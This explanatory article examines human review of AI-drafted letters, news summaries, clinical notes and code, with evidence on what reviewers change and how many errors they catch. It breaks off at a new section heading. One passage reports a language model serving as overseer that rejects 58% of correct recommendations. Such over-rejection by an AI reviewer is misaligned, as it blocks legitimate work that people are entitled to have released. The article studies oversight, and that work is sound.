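# What is lost when human review before release is removed from an AI workflow

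## What is a pre-release human review step?

A pre-release human review step is a point in a workflow where a person reads an AI-written draft, and may change or stop it, before it reaches anyone outside the organization. Customer-service teams, newsrooms, hospitals, government departments and software companies all use the step, under names such as approval, editing, code review and "human in the loop". Some have begun to test working without it. In August 2026 the New York Times was testing AI-generated summaries in its search function, the newsroom's first test of AI text that no journalist or editor checks before publication, as Aarli-Grøndalen reported in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk* (2026), citing the news site Semafor. The union there wants human control to be required. How much the newspaper loses by skipping review depends on what a reviewer would have done with the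 summaries, which the word "review" does not specify.

### From request to release

The British government's published record of the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a pilot as of December 2025, describes how staff use AI to answer emails. When a parent writes in about school admissions, for example, a staff member pastes the email into the tool. Software searches the department's briefing packs for relevant passages and passes them to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which drafts an answer. The staff member reads the draft, edits or rewrites it where needed, copies it into a new email, checks it again, adds the address and sends it. The department expected drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one, but the record includes no estimate of how long staff spend reading the drafts. The department hoped to handle some 800 of its 1,000 monthly queries this way.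 A company's reply to a customer about a refund follows much the same steps, with order records and refund rules in place of briefing packs.

A draft may have to pass an automated check, run by software or another AI model, before it reaches the reader. The department's tool has only a simple guard rail, which restricts the model to the briefing packs and substitutes a stock apology when a question falls outside them. This does little about an on-topic answer that misstates the pack. Human review varies too. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, which 30 people were using in its trial phase in August 2025, divides the work among authors, reviewers and approvers, so a letter may go through several people before it is sent.

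News summaries go through a shorter process. At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, a model summarises a reporter's finished story, the reporter checks the summary, and an editor checks it again. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports the newspaper's estimates that the reporter's check takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes and the editor's takes a minute or two, while writing a summary by hand takes three to five minutes. About one summary in ten needs a fix. These figures are one editor's guesses, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model proposes headlines and search terms for roughly 200 articles a day, and a second model checks the proposals before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six proposals across all the newsrooms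 that use the system.

For a code change, an AI agent writes a patch, software runs the project's tests on it, and a human reviewer examines the result in a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line against the existing code. The reviewer can also run the patch to check how it behaves. The reviewer then approves it, asks for changes or declines it, and only an approved patch gets merged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) assigns this decision to a named person. It also warns against reading much into reports of how much code passes through review, because volume doesn't show how deeply anyone reviewed the code, how many defects escaped, or whether the human changed a single verdict.

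### Three jobs with one name

The reviewer in these workflows may do any of three things. In sign-off, the reviewer approves a finished draft without systematically comparing it with its sources. In a source check, the reviewer compares the draft with its sources. In independent redoing, the most demanding of the three, the reviewer produces an answer without looking at the draft and then compares the two.

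Other fields also distinguish between kinds of review. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for translators, *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), reserves "review" for examining the translated text by itself and "revision" for examining it against the original. In hospitals, two nurses often check a high-risk drug before giving it. In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) found the same confusion that now surrounds AI review and proposed definitions to resolve it. They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. When a nurse uses professional knowledge to spot that the prescription itself is wrong, they call it a "plausibility review". Calculating the dose again is neither of these, because it produces new information that somebody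 then has to compare with the old.

Sign-off is close to a plausibility review. It can catch a rude sentence, an odd claim or a breach of a policy the reader knows by heart. A believable wrong date will usually get through, since nothing on the page marks it as wrong. A source check can catch the date, but checking every sentence against the education department's packs, which run from 20 to 200 pages each, brings back some of the manual searching the tool was built to remove. Guidelines at the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK do require journalists to go through AI summaries line by line, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*.

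The kind of review also depends on who does the reading. A reporter at Bergens Tidende who spends thirty seconds skimming a summary of a story they finished ten minutes ago still has the story in mind, so the skim comes close to a source check. If an editor spends the same time on the summary without opening the story, the review is a sign-off.

One form of review is to redo the work independently. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American audit regulator's standard on evidence, lists "reperformance", in which the auditor independently carries out a procedure that company staff have already carried out. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* calls for two people to check separately, neither knowing the other's result, because people who have seen an answer tend to see it again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independently formed human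 and machine judgments was more accurate than showing people the machine's advice. But in a randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (March 2026), separate checks by two nurses improved detection only among experienced nurses, not among those early in their careers. Redoing all of an AI draft also takes up most of the time the AI saved.

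An older simulation shows how much the result of a review depends on whether the reviewer's task suits the error. Researchers planted two errors in a drug-preparation task, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. According to ECRI, nurses checking alone caught the wrong vial 54% of the time and the wrong dose 9% of the time. With a second checker, the rates were 100% and 33%. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that a checker can find the wrong vial by comparing labels, but must draw on their own knowledge to notice the wrong dose. They add that people absorbed in mechanical comparison seem to find it hard to switch to critical thinking. The scenarios also used different drugs, so the gap may have other causes.

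An approval log seldom records whether the reviewer carefully checked a draft against its sources or rubber-stamped it, that is, approved it routinely with little or no checking. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cautions that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

### Counting what the reader does

Suppose 100 drafts reach a reader, and an auditor with plenty of time later determines which were right. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity each wrong draft contains exactly one error that matters.

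| | Draft right | Draft wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | 76 (correct releases) | 8 (escaped errors) | 84 |
| **Reviewer rejects or changes** | 4 (false rejections) | 12 (caught errors) | 16 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The *draft error rate* is the share of drafts that contain at least one error that matters before review. In this example it is 20 in 100, or 20%. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. An *escaped error* is one still present when the work is released. There are 8 in the 100 drafts, which is the draft error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses (20% × 40% = 8%). A *false rejection* occurs when the reviewer changes or rejects something that was correct. This happened with 4 of the 80 correct drafts, or 5%.

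A real draft can contain more than one error. If a letter has three and the reader fixes two, the catch rate is respectable, but the letter still goes out with an error. The reader can also notice an error and replace it with something wrong.

The organisation normally sees only the right-hand column, which shows that the reviewer accepted 84 drafts and touched 16. It does not know that 8 of the accepted drafts were wrong or that 4 of the touched drafts were fine. A reviewer who picked 16 drafts at random would leave the same record. The share of correct verdicts is not much better as a guide, because this reviewer got 88 of 100 right and a person who approved everything unread would have got 80.

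Filling in the middle columns requires someone to identify which drafts contain errors, and the count depends on who checks. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes (software that writes up medical consultations), cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the higher figure is right, the clinicians missed errors in at least about three-quarters of the notes that had any. An audit by readers with the same blind spots as the original reviewer would understate the draft error rate and overstate the catch rate.

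Catch rate and false rejections have to be read together, because a reviewer can raise the first simply by refusing more. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory psychologists use for telling a faint signal from noise. It separates the ability to tell wrong from right, written *d′*, from the readiness to reject, written *c*:

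d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is about 1.9 and c about 0.7, which means some reluctance to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which puts language models in the overseer's seat, gives the case of one that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. Its d′ works out at about 2.1, hardly better than the invented human's, but c is about −1.3. Given the same 100 drafts it would stop practically all 20 wrong ones, along with 46 of the 80 that were fine. (The labels are not standard. In *Beyond AI advice* a "hit" means accepting correct advice, so the hit rates in the two papers measure opposite acts.)

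Data from actual use rarely fit the table. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated check over 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they did not, so clinicians tended to use the better drafts. But the unused drafts contained 989 errors in total, so at least 449 of those drafts had none that the check could find. Some of these were presumably false rejections. Others may have gone unused because the clinician preferred to write the reply, and the counts don't show how many drafts fall into each group.

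### The loss is a difference between two workflows

Removing the reader lets through only those of the 12 caught errors in the table that nothing else would have stopped. Suppose the software that sends the replies also checks every order number against the database and would have blocked 3 of the 12. Then 17 faulty replies per hundred drafts go out without the reader, compared with 8 with the reader. The loss is those 9 additional errors, plus whatever harm they do. It has to be weighed against the 4 correct drafts that the reader would have delayed or spoiled.

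Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the general case for comparing whole workflows. Two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One reads it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A stopwatch favours the second analyst, who has in effect borrowed twenty-eight minutes against two wrong figures that someone else will find. Lijo therefore defines *excess escaped defects* as

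δ = Pr(D<sub>A</sub> = 1) − Pr(D<sub>B</sub> = 1)

where D equals 1 if an independent audit finds a defect in the finished work, and the auditor does not know which workflow produced it. Lijo's A and B are work with AI and work without it. The same subtraction serves when A is the workflow that releases drafts unread and B the one with a reader; in the example above, δ = 17% − 8% = 9 percentage points.

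Removing a reviewer, even a diligent one, can leave accuracy unchanged. In an experiment by Lijo, a small model drafted 140 financial briefs without an error. A second model, acting as reviewer, checked every line of the 20 drafts it received and made no corrections.

How much a human reviewer contributes also depends on the rest of the workflow. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of controlling errors in the American food-assistance programme. In one, staff review only the cases an AI has flagged; in the other, ordinary review continues as well and can find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI flags 60% of the errors it is able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target with flags alone and 25 with both. When it flags all of them, the counts are 21 and 27. Better flagging reduces the number of jurisdictions that ordinary review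 adds from eight to six, but ordinary review still helps because the AI cannot detect some types of error.

People also adjust to whether someone else will check their work. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that two checkers may each rely on the other and pay less attention. A reporter who knows an editor will look next might read more carefully once the editor is gone. Counting the editor's past corrections would then overstate the loss. Only comparing the workflow with and without the editor, in actual use, would show whether this happens.

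Correction after release also belongs in the comparison, though it is worth less. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, distinguish moderation that holds a contribution back until it is approved from moderation that publishes at once and repairs later. When repair comes later, the damage is visible at least briefly. A wrong sentence on a web page can be fixed within the hour, but a letter with the wrong deadline can't be changed once it has arrived.

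### What else the reader supplies

A reviewer may also decide that an accurate, courteous reply should not go out at all, because the person needs a phone call or the matter belongs with a lawyer. That decision never appears as a corrected error, and the need for it is easy to miss when the draft is fluent. In the patient-message data, failure to escalate a case that needed care was 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts clinicians used than in those they did not use.

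The person who reads the work before release may also be accountable for it. Trattner describes the Norwegian order of checks as cheapest first, with the people responsible for the story last. This gives people someone to complain to, a benefit separate from the share of errors the review catches. But the European Union's data protection supervisor, in a paper on human oversight (EDPS (2025)), warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

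Finally, corrections can improve later drafts if somebody collects them. ISO's vocabulary separates a correction, which removes an error, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. A clerk who fixes the same wrong opening hours in forty letters has corrected each letter but taken no corrective action. Journalists who use Djinn, a tool that searches public documents for possible stories, rate its output thumbs-up or thumbs-down to train its news judgement, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025*. Reviewers' mistaken rejections are recorded too, and a system trained on them learns to avoid correct output.

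## What do reviewers change in AI drafts?

Most of the changes researchers have counted involve specific details, such as a drug dose, the name of a test or information missing from the draft. Changes of tone are rare in medical notes, where the counts are most detailed. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and software projects because their systems keep both the draft and the final version. Comparing the two shows what people changed but not whether the draft was wrong, which few of the studies checked.

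### Small repairs and invented quotations

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations in 2026 what it takes to check AI output, and none had measured it. At Schibsted Media, the group that owns VG and Bergens Tidende, a second model rejects one in six of the headlines and search terms that another model proposes. That rate does appear to be a count, but the rejections are made by a model, so some of the rejected headlines may have been usable.

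The development editor at Bergens Tidende guesses that one in ten AI summaries needs a fix. Reporters there publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, so that would mean about two fixes daily. Most involve awkward grammar or a main point that the reporter thinks the summary left out. The editor reports "almost never" seeing hallucinations, meaning content the model made up. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way, though one could have gone unnoticed.

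An employee of Schibsted Media told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". Trattner thinks both people can be right, since the employee was talking about AI content in general and the other person about summaries of a story the reporter has just finished. The narrow task may produce fewer errors, or reporters who know the story may spot them faster, but Trattner cannot separate the two effects. Reporters may also skim and miss some errors. Trattner discloses ties to all three organisations. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper.

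*Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) describes how the newspaper Fjell-Ljom has used AI on hundreds of jobs since January, including summaries, rewritten press releases and draft stories. The models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, lost important context and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources allowed. When asked to summarise the minutes of a meeting, a model several times added quotations that were not in the minutes. Their content was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words, so a reader checking only whether the summary was true would have missed the problem. Having the model check its own quotations in an extra step made this less of a problem. The newspaper now runs its models on its own machine, and Vold concedes that such local models are not always as strong as others.

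### Wrong facts

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic count at the University of California, Irvine, where software listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Every note in the sample had edits. They marked each word that a clinician had inserted, deleted or replaced, then grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering the shortest run of sentences that contained the change. Eight coders labelled the edits by subject, and one edit could have several labels.

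| What the edit touched | Share of 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Lay wording or jargon | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

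The labels in the table record only what each edit was about, so the table can't be read as a list of error rates. Under medication, one clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, which looks like the correction of a mishearing. Another replaced the brand name Lexapro with the name of its active ingredient, escitalopram. Other edits also look like corrections of fact, such as changing a hospital stay to an emergency visit or naming a different joint. But Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the edit was right, and they had no recordings to check against.

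*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving an error rate. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used similar software for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of these drafts. Another 9.3% contained something people had said during the visit that the software had misattributed or should have left out. Omissions were the most common fault, at 18%, and bias was reported in 1.1%.

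The physicians also rated how much harm each fault might do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Mentioning the patient's ability to use a computer got a 1, wrongly recording that the patient was on methadone got a 3, and wrongly recording that the patient had diabetes got a 4. An instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, when that was not the plan, got a 5. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained a fault rated 4 or 5. Hallucinations received these ratings more often (9 of 41) than omissions did (7 of 64). The ratings are physicians' guesses about harm from errors in their own notes, and each physician applied the scale alone.

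The software also mixes up patients with other people. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit. One draft had given the patient a spouse's transplant history. Another had picked up a nurse's conversation in the room about a different patient's chemotherapy orders. The clinician who was in the room can spot either error at once, but a later reader of the note would be unlikely to.

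In software, the closest equivalent to a factual error is a bug. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had prepared with an AI coding agent. Projects merged 475 of them, including 214 that were revised before merging. Of those 214, 102 (47.7%) received at least one bug fix, or about a fifth of all merged pull requests. Many of the bugs came from code that handled failures too optimistically. In one case, the agent's code issued a warning when a file operation failed, and a developer changed it to stop the program so that it wouldn't continue with corrupted data.

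The drafts in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such errors.

### What the draft leaves out

The Davis survey defined an omission as anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. By that definition, two physicians can disagree about whether a draft has an omission without either being wrong. Some omissions matter a great deal. One draft left out a patient's report of weight loss and fatigue, an omission the physician rated 4 for potential harm. In the Irvine interviews, clinicians described adding "pertinent negatives", which are symptoms they asked about and the patient denied. These help later readers see which diagnoses the clinician considered.

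An audit of 50 AI drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions. The item missing from each draft was also missing from many of the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same six cases, 21 of 36 in total. A reviewer who adds such an item may therefore be improving on what the hospital would have had without AI. The audit found one invention as well, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

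AI drafts of replies to patients tend to leave out questions that clinicians would ask. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) draws on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Three small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and about medication in 5%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

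The figure of 146,000 makes the test sound bigger than it was. About 144,000 of the exchanges were training material, and the evaluation used three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. Nor did the researchers record clinicians editing drafts. They took a reply that a clinician had written and used a language model to match it against the AI draft, sentence by sentence. Text found only in the draft counted as an expected deletion, and text found only in the clinician's reply as an expected addition. This gives two measures: precision *P*, the share of the draft the clinician could keep, and recall *R*, the share of the clinician's reply already present in the draft. The score combines them:

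F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a list of themes to cover, produced drafts that contained nearly half of what the clinician wanted to say (recall 0.43), but much of their content was material the clinician would have cut (precision 0.20). The claim that AI drafts could save about a quarter of the editing comes from this model's published score of 0.26.

Seegmiller and colleagues then ran the same comparison using one clinician's reply in place of the AI draft and another clinician's reply as the reference, and the score was 0.24. By this measure, a clinician would need to rewrite a colleague's reply about as much as an AI draft, so it is hard to treat every mismatch as a mistake by the AI. The comparison doesn't fully support the phrase "AI mistakes" in the headline of the university's own account. The missing questions are stronger evidence of a fault, since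 clinicians as a group ask them often and the untrained models hardly ever did. After training on examples built around the themes, the small models asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

### Structure and length

Clinicians at Irvine turned long paragraphs into lists, moved items to the section where colleagues would look for them and cut repetition. Of the 30 interviewed, 26 mentioned editing to make notes more professional or quicker to review, slightly more than mentioned any other purpose. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, which included correcting mishearings and confusion between speakers. These figures show how many clinicians mentioned each purpose, not what share of edits served it.

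A common complaint about AI-drafted replies to patients is that they are too long. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' replies and that clinicians almost always had to edit them before sending. One of the 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians'.

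Much of the revision to code was structural. In the 214 revised pull requests in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, developers changed documentation in 29.0%, reorganised code without changing what it did in 27.1%, and changed style, such as naming and formatting, in 23.4%. They also made housekeeping changes in 21.0%, such as updating a version number the agent had overlooked, and added or altered tests in 16.4%. Some pull requests fall into more than one category. Software can check formatting and some naming rules automatically, so part of this work would continue without a human reviewer, but deciding that two pieces of code should be combined takes more judgement.

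### Tone

Reviewers can't look up the right tone for a reply as they can a dose, and their preferences differ by job. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which staff chose to start from the AI draft 19.4% of the time when one was offered. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warmer ones. If a clinic moved review from its physicians to its support staff, the tone of its replies might change even if the model stayed the same.

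Several pilots covered by Hu and colleagues had similar results. In one, some physicians complained of an "overly nice tone". In the examples from that pilot, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, so a disliked tone does not always lead to an edit. In another, more than 90% of the nurses thought the drafts improved empathy and tone, though only 12 took part. A third study, which used messages from unhappy patients, warned that AI replies could inflame an emotional exchange.

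Clinicians may not reliably predict how a letter will sound to patients. In one simulation in the same review, lay readers' satisfaction with a reply did not necessarily follow clinicians' ratings of its empathy and information. In another, volunteers gave higher empathy scores to replies labelled as human than to replies labelled as a chatbot's. With only five volunteers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that readers' sense of tone depends partly on who they think wrote the text.

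This makes the loss from removing a tone check hard to predict. A physician who cuts the sympathy from a draft may make it better in the eyes of other physicians but worse for the patient. Dartmouth's researchers see the model's warmth as useful because it reminds hurried doctors to say they are sorry that someone feels ill. The loss is easier to predict when a draft contains an insulting or callous sentence, since most readers would presumably object to it.

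### Policy and law

Of the 30 clinicians interviewed at Irvine, 25 said they edited to meet billing, legal or evidential requirements, which are at least written down. A surgeon made sure notes recorded enough weeks of physiotherapy, because an insurer would not approve the operation otherwise. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Changes in certainty made up only 4.1% of the edits in the earlier count, but that count would usually include a billing detail under tests or diagnosis. The share of edits that clinicians make to meet such requirements is therefore unknown.

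The best evidence on whether reviewers agree about a rule comes from content moderation, where people decide whether posts breach a platform's policy. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

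*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators of large Reddit forums judged old comments from their own forums, whose rules they knew. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in the first study and 13% in the second. Kappa in the first study was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of the comments. The moderators' judgements differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 28% of cases in the first study and 26% in the second.

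Written rules reduce disagreement between annotators somewhat. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.522 when they applied Facebook's community standards and 0.366 when they went by personal opinion. More detailed guidance doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators applied finished guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 by discussion and left ten to a third person. Most disputes across the whole dataset concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats.

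Annotators agree much more about posts at the extremes. The same two annotators never disagreed about posts in the "safe" group. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers judged each of 540,000 tweets against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. They agreed only moderately overall, and most on the more extreme hate speech. Most AI-written business letters presumably come nowhere near breaking a rule, so reviewers would disagree about far fewer of them than these figures suggest. They would disagree mostly about borderline letters, which are also the ones an organisation might most want a person to read.

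### One sentence, several verdicts

Suppose a patient asks about a new blood-pressure pill, and the AI drafts an accurate reply that ends with "If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage." The Dartmouth researchers include this sentence in their list of things clinicians write to patients, as an example of planning for what might go wrong. One clinician might leave it in because dizziness could lead to a fall. Another might delete it because it gives the patient one more thing to watch for and worry about. A third might keep the advice but object to "triage", a word some patients won't know.

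Clinicians differ over such lines. The researchers had three clinicians answer each of 40 messages and measured how well one person's choice of themes predicted another's. Across all themes the score was 0.62 out of 1, but for backup plans like this one it was 0.06. Some clinicians told the researchers that such plans were not worth the burden they place on patients.

If 30 out of 100 qualified clinicians would delete the sentence (an invented number), there is a 30% chance that a single reviewer deletes it, depending on who is on duty. Two reviewers working separately would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). By contrast, if 98 out of 100 would correct a wrong dose once it was pointed out, two reviewers who had both noticed it would disagree only about 4% of the time.

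An audit's result also depends on the auditor, since one from the 30 will record the deletion as a caught error and one from the 70 will record it as a false rejection. A catch rate for such matters has no meaning until someone decides who settles them, whether a senior editor, a majority of a panel or the people who receive the letters.

Having a panel review each case makes decisions more consistent but takes more of the moderators' time. Koshy and colleagues built a system that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and sends only those to several people. In a simulation on a large set of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. With a smaller dataset and a real forum rule, 60% of the cases had to go to a panel to achieve this.

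### From edits to value

An organisation thinking of dropping review will probably look first at its edit log. If reviewers change 40% of drafts, fewer than 40% may need a reviewer, because many edits are a matter of preference, as Guo and colleagues say of the clinicians they interviewed. In an experiment for *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, researchers showed annotators 30 machine translations that a native speaker had chosen to edit and 30 that the speaker had left alone. The annotators thought that 16 of the 30 edited sentences had needed no editing. Among the 30 left alone they found one fault, a missing capital letter. The edits mostly improved the text, although in one case the speaker introduced a mistake by repeating a word.

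People also revise each other's work, so some editing would happen whoever wrote the draft. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* is one of the few studies that compares the two. Projects merged 54.9% of the accepted AI pull requests without revision, and 58.5% of the accepted human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Projects rejected more of the AI pull requests (16.2%, compared with 9.0%), but 59 of the 92 rejected AI pull requests had no explanation, and several of the others had been superseded by another solution.

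An unedited draft is just as ambiguous. At Davis, according to the software vendor's figures, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes entirely unedited. Some of those notes were probably fine, and some may have gone into the record unread. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialty explains part of this range, since ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors. But the differences seem too large to reflect only how well the software worked for each physician. Habit, taste and care must account for much of the range, and the log doesn't show how much each contributed.

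Software projects keep better records of review, but the records still have gaps. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined projects that receive pull requests from both AI agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those the only reviewers were other AI agents, so a human left a recorded review on roughly 30% of the agents' pull requests. According to the study, developers may have read others without commenting, so an organisation that counted every approved pull request as reviewed by a person would be guessing about the other 70%.

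The Davis figures give a rough estimate of how far edits overstate the need for review. Physicians edited about 85 in every 100 notes. When they rated drafts for safety, only about 32 in 100 had a fault that they thought carried any risk, and about 5 in 100 had one that might do serious harm. The two samples differ but come from the same pilot. If they are comparable, at least 53 of every 100 notes were edited even though the physician would have seen no risk in the draft. Those edits may still have been useful to the billing office or the next doctor to read the note. The pilot did not measure how many of the drafts that might do serious harm were corrected before signing, which is the figure that matters for patient safety.

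## How many known errors do reviewers catch?

Twenty American physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a third of the errors in them. Journal reviewers find a similar share of the serious errors that researchers insert into manuscripts. People who check single figures against a table do much better, unless they have to understand a rule to recognize the error. In each case, the researchers knew where the errors were before the review began.

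### Planting errors

Edit logs don't record the errors that reviewers leave in, so researchers measure catch rates by giving reviewers documents with known errors. They insert the errors themselves or choose drafts whose errors they have already identified, and record where each one is. Reviewers don't see this record. In some studies, pointing out an error counts as catching it, even if the reviewer doesn't correct it. To measure false rejections, researchers also include correct material and count the changes reviewers make to it.

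Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer review, a language model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. People who rated 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them, so a reader might notice the awkward join without understanding the error. The AI review systems in the study also did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. But planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones if a researcher chooses unusually subtle errors to make the test demanding. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) and concedes that nobody knows how they compare with the errors in real papers.

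Planted errors are also more common than errors in most reviewers' actual work. In the physicians' experiment, 4 of the 18 drafts contained one. At Davis, physicians thought about 5% of their AI-drafted notes had a fault that might do serious harm. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so an experiment's catch rate is probably higher than the rate in a workflow where nearly every draft is fine.

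Participants also usually know they are in a study. They may read more carefully for that reason, or less carefully because no patient or customer will receive the text.

### Replies to patients

The experiment closest to everyday review of AI drafts comes from MedStar Health, an American hospital group. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe giving 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. One draft contained a typographical error, one gave outdated vaccination advice and one misstated the urgency of a possible blood clot. Another failed to raise the possibility of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

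Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that the typographical error was in the name of a medication. The patient with signs of ketoacidosis was a child, and the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Only 5 of the 20 physicians caught that error, and at least 13 missed each of the four. Together, the physicians made at most 28 of a possible 80 catches. One physician caught all four errors, so the other 19 caught at most slightly more than one each on average.

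Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in place. In an edit log, those replies would look as if a physician had improved them. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

With only 20 physicians, the catch rate for any one error is imprecise, so five catches out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. Each kind of error also appeared in only one draft, and an error in a different message about ketoacidosis might have been easier or harder to catch. Biro and Ratwani give no count of false rejections in the 14 sound drafts. But the overall catch rate was low enough that, even if the true rate were one and a half times as high, about half the errors would still reach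 patients.

### Figures and rules

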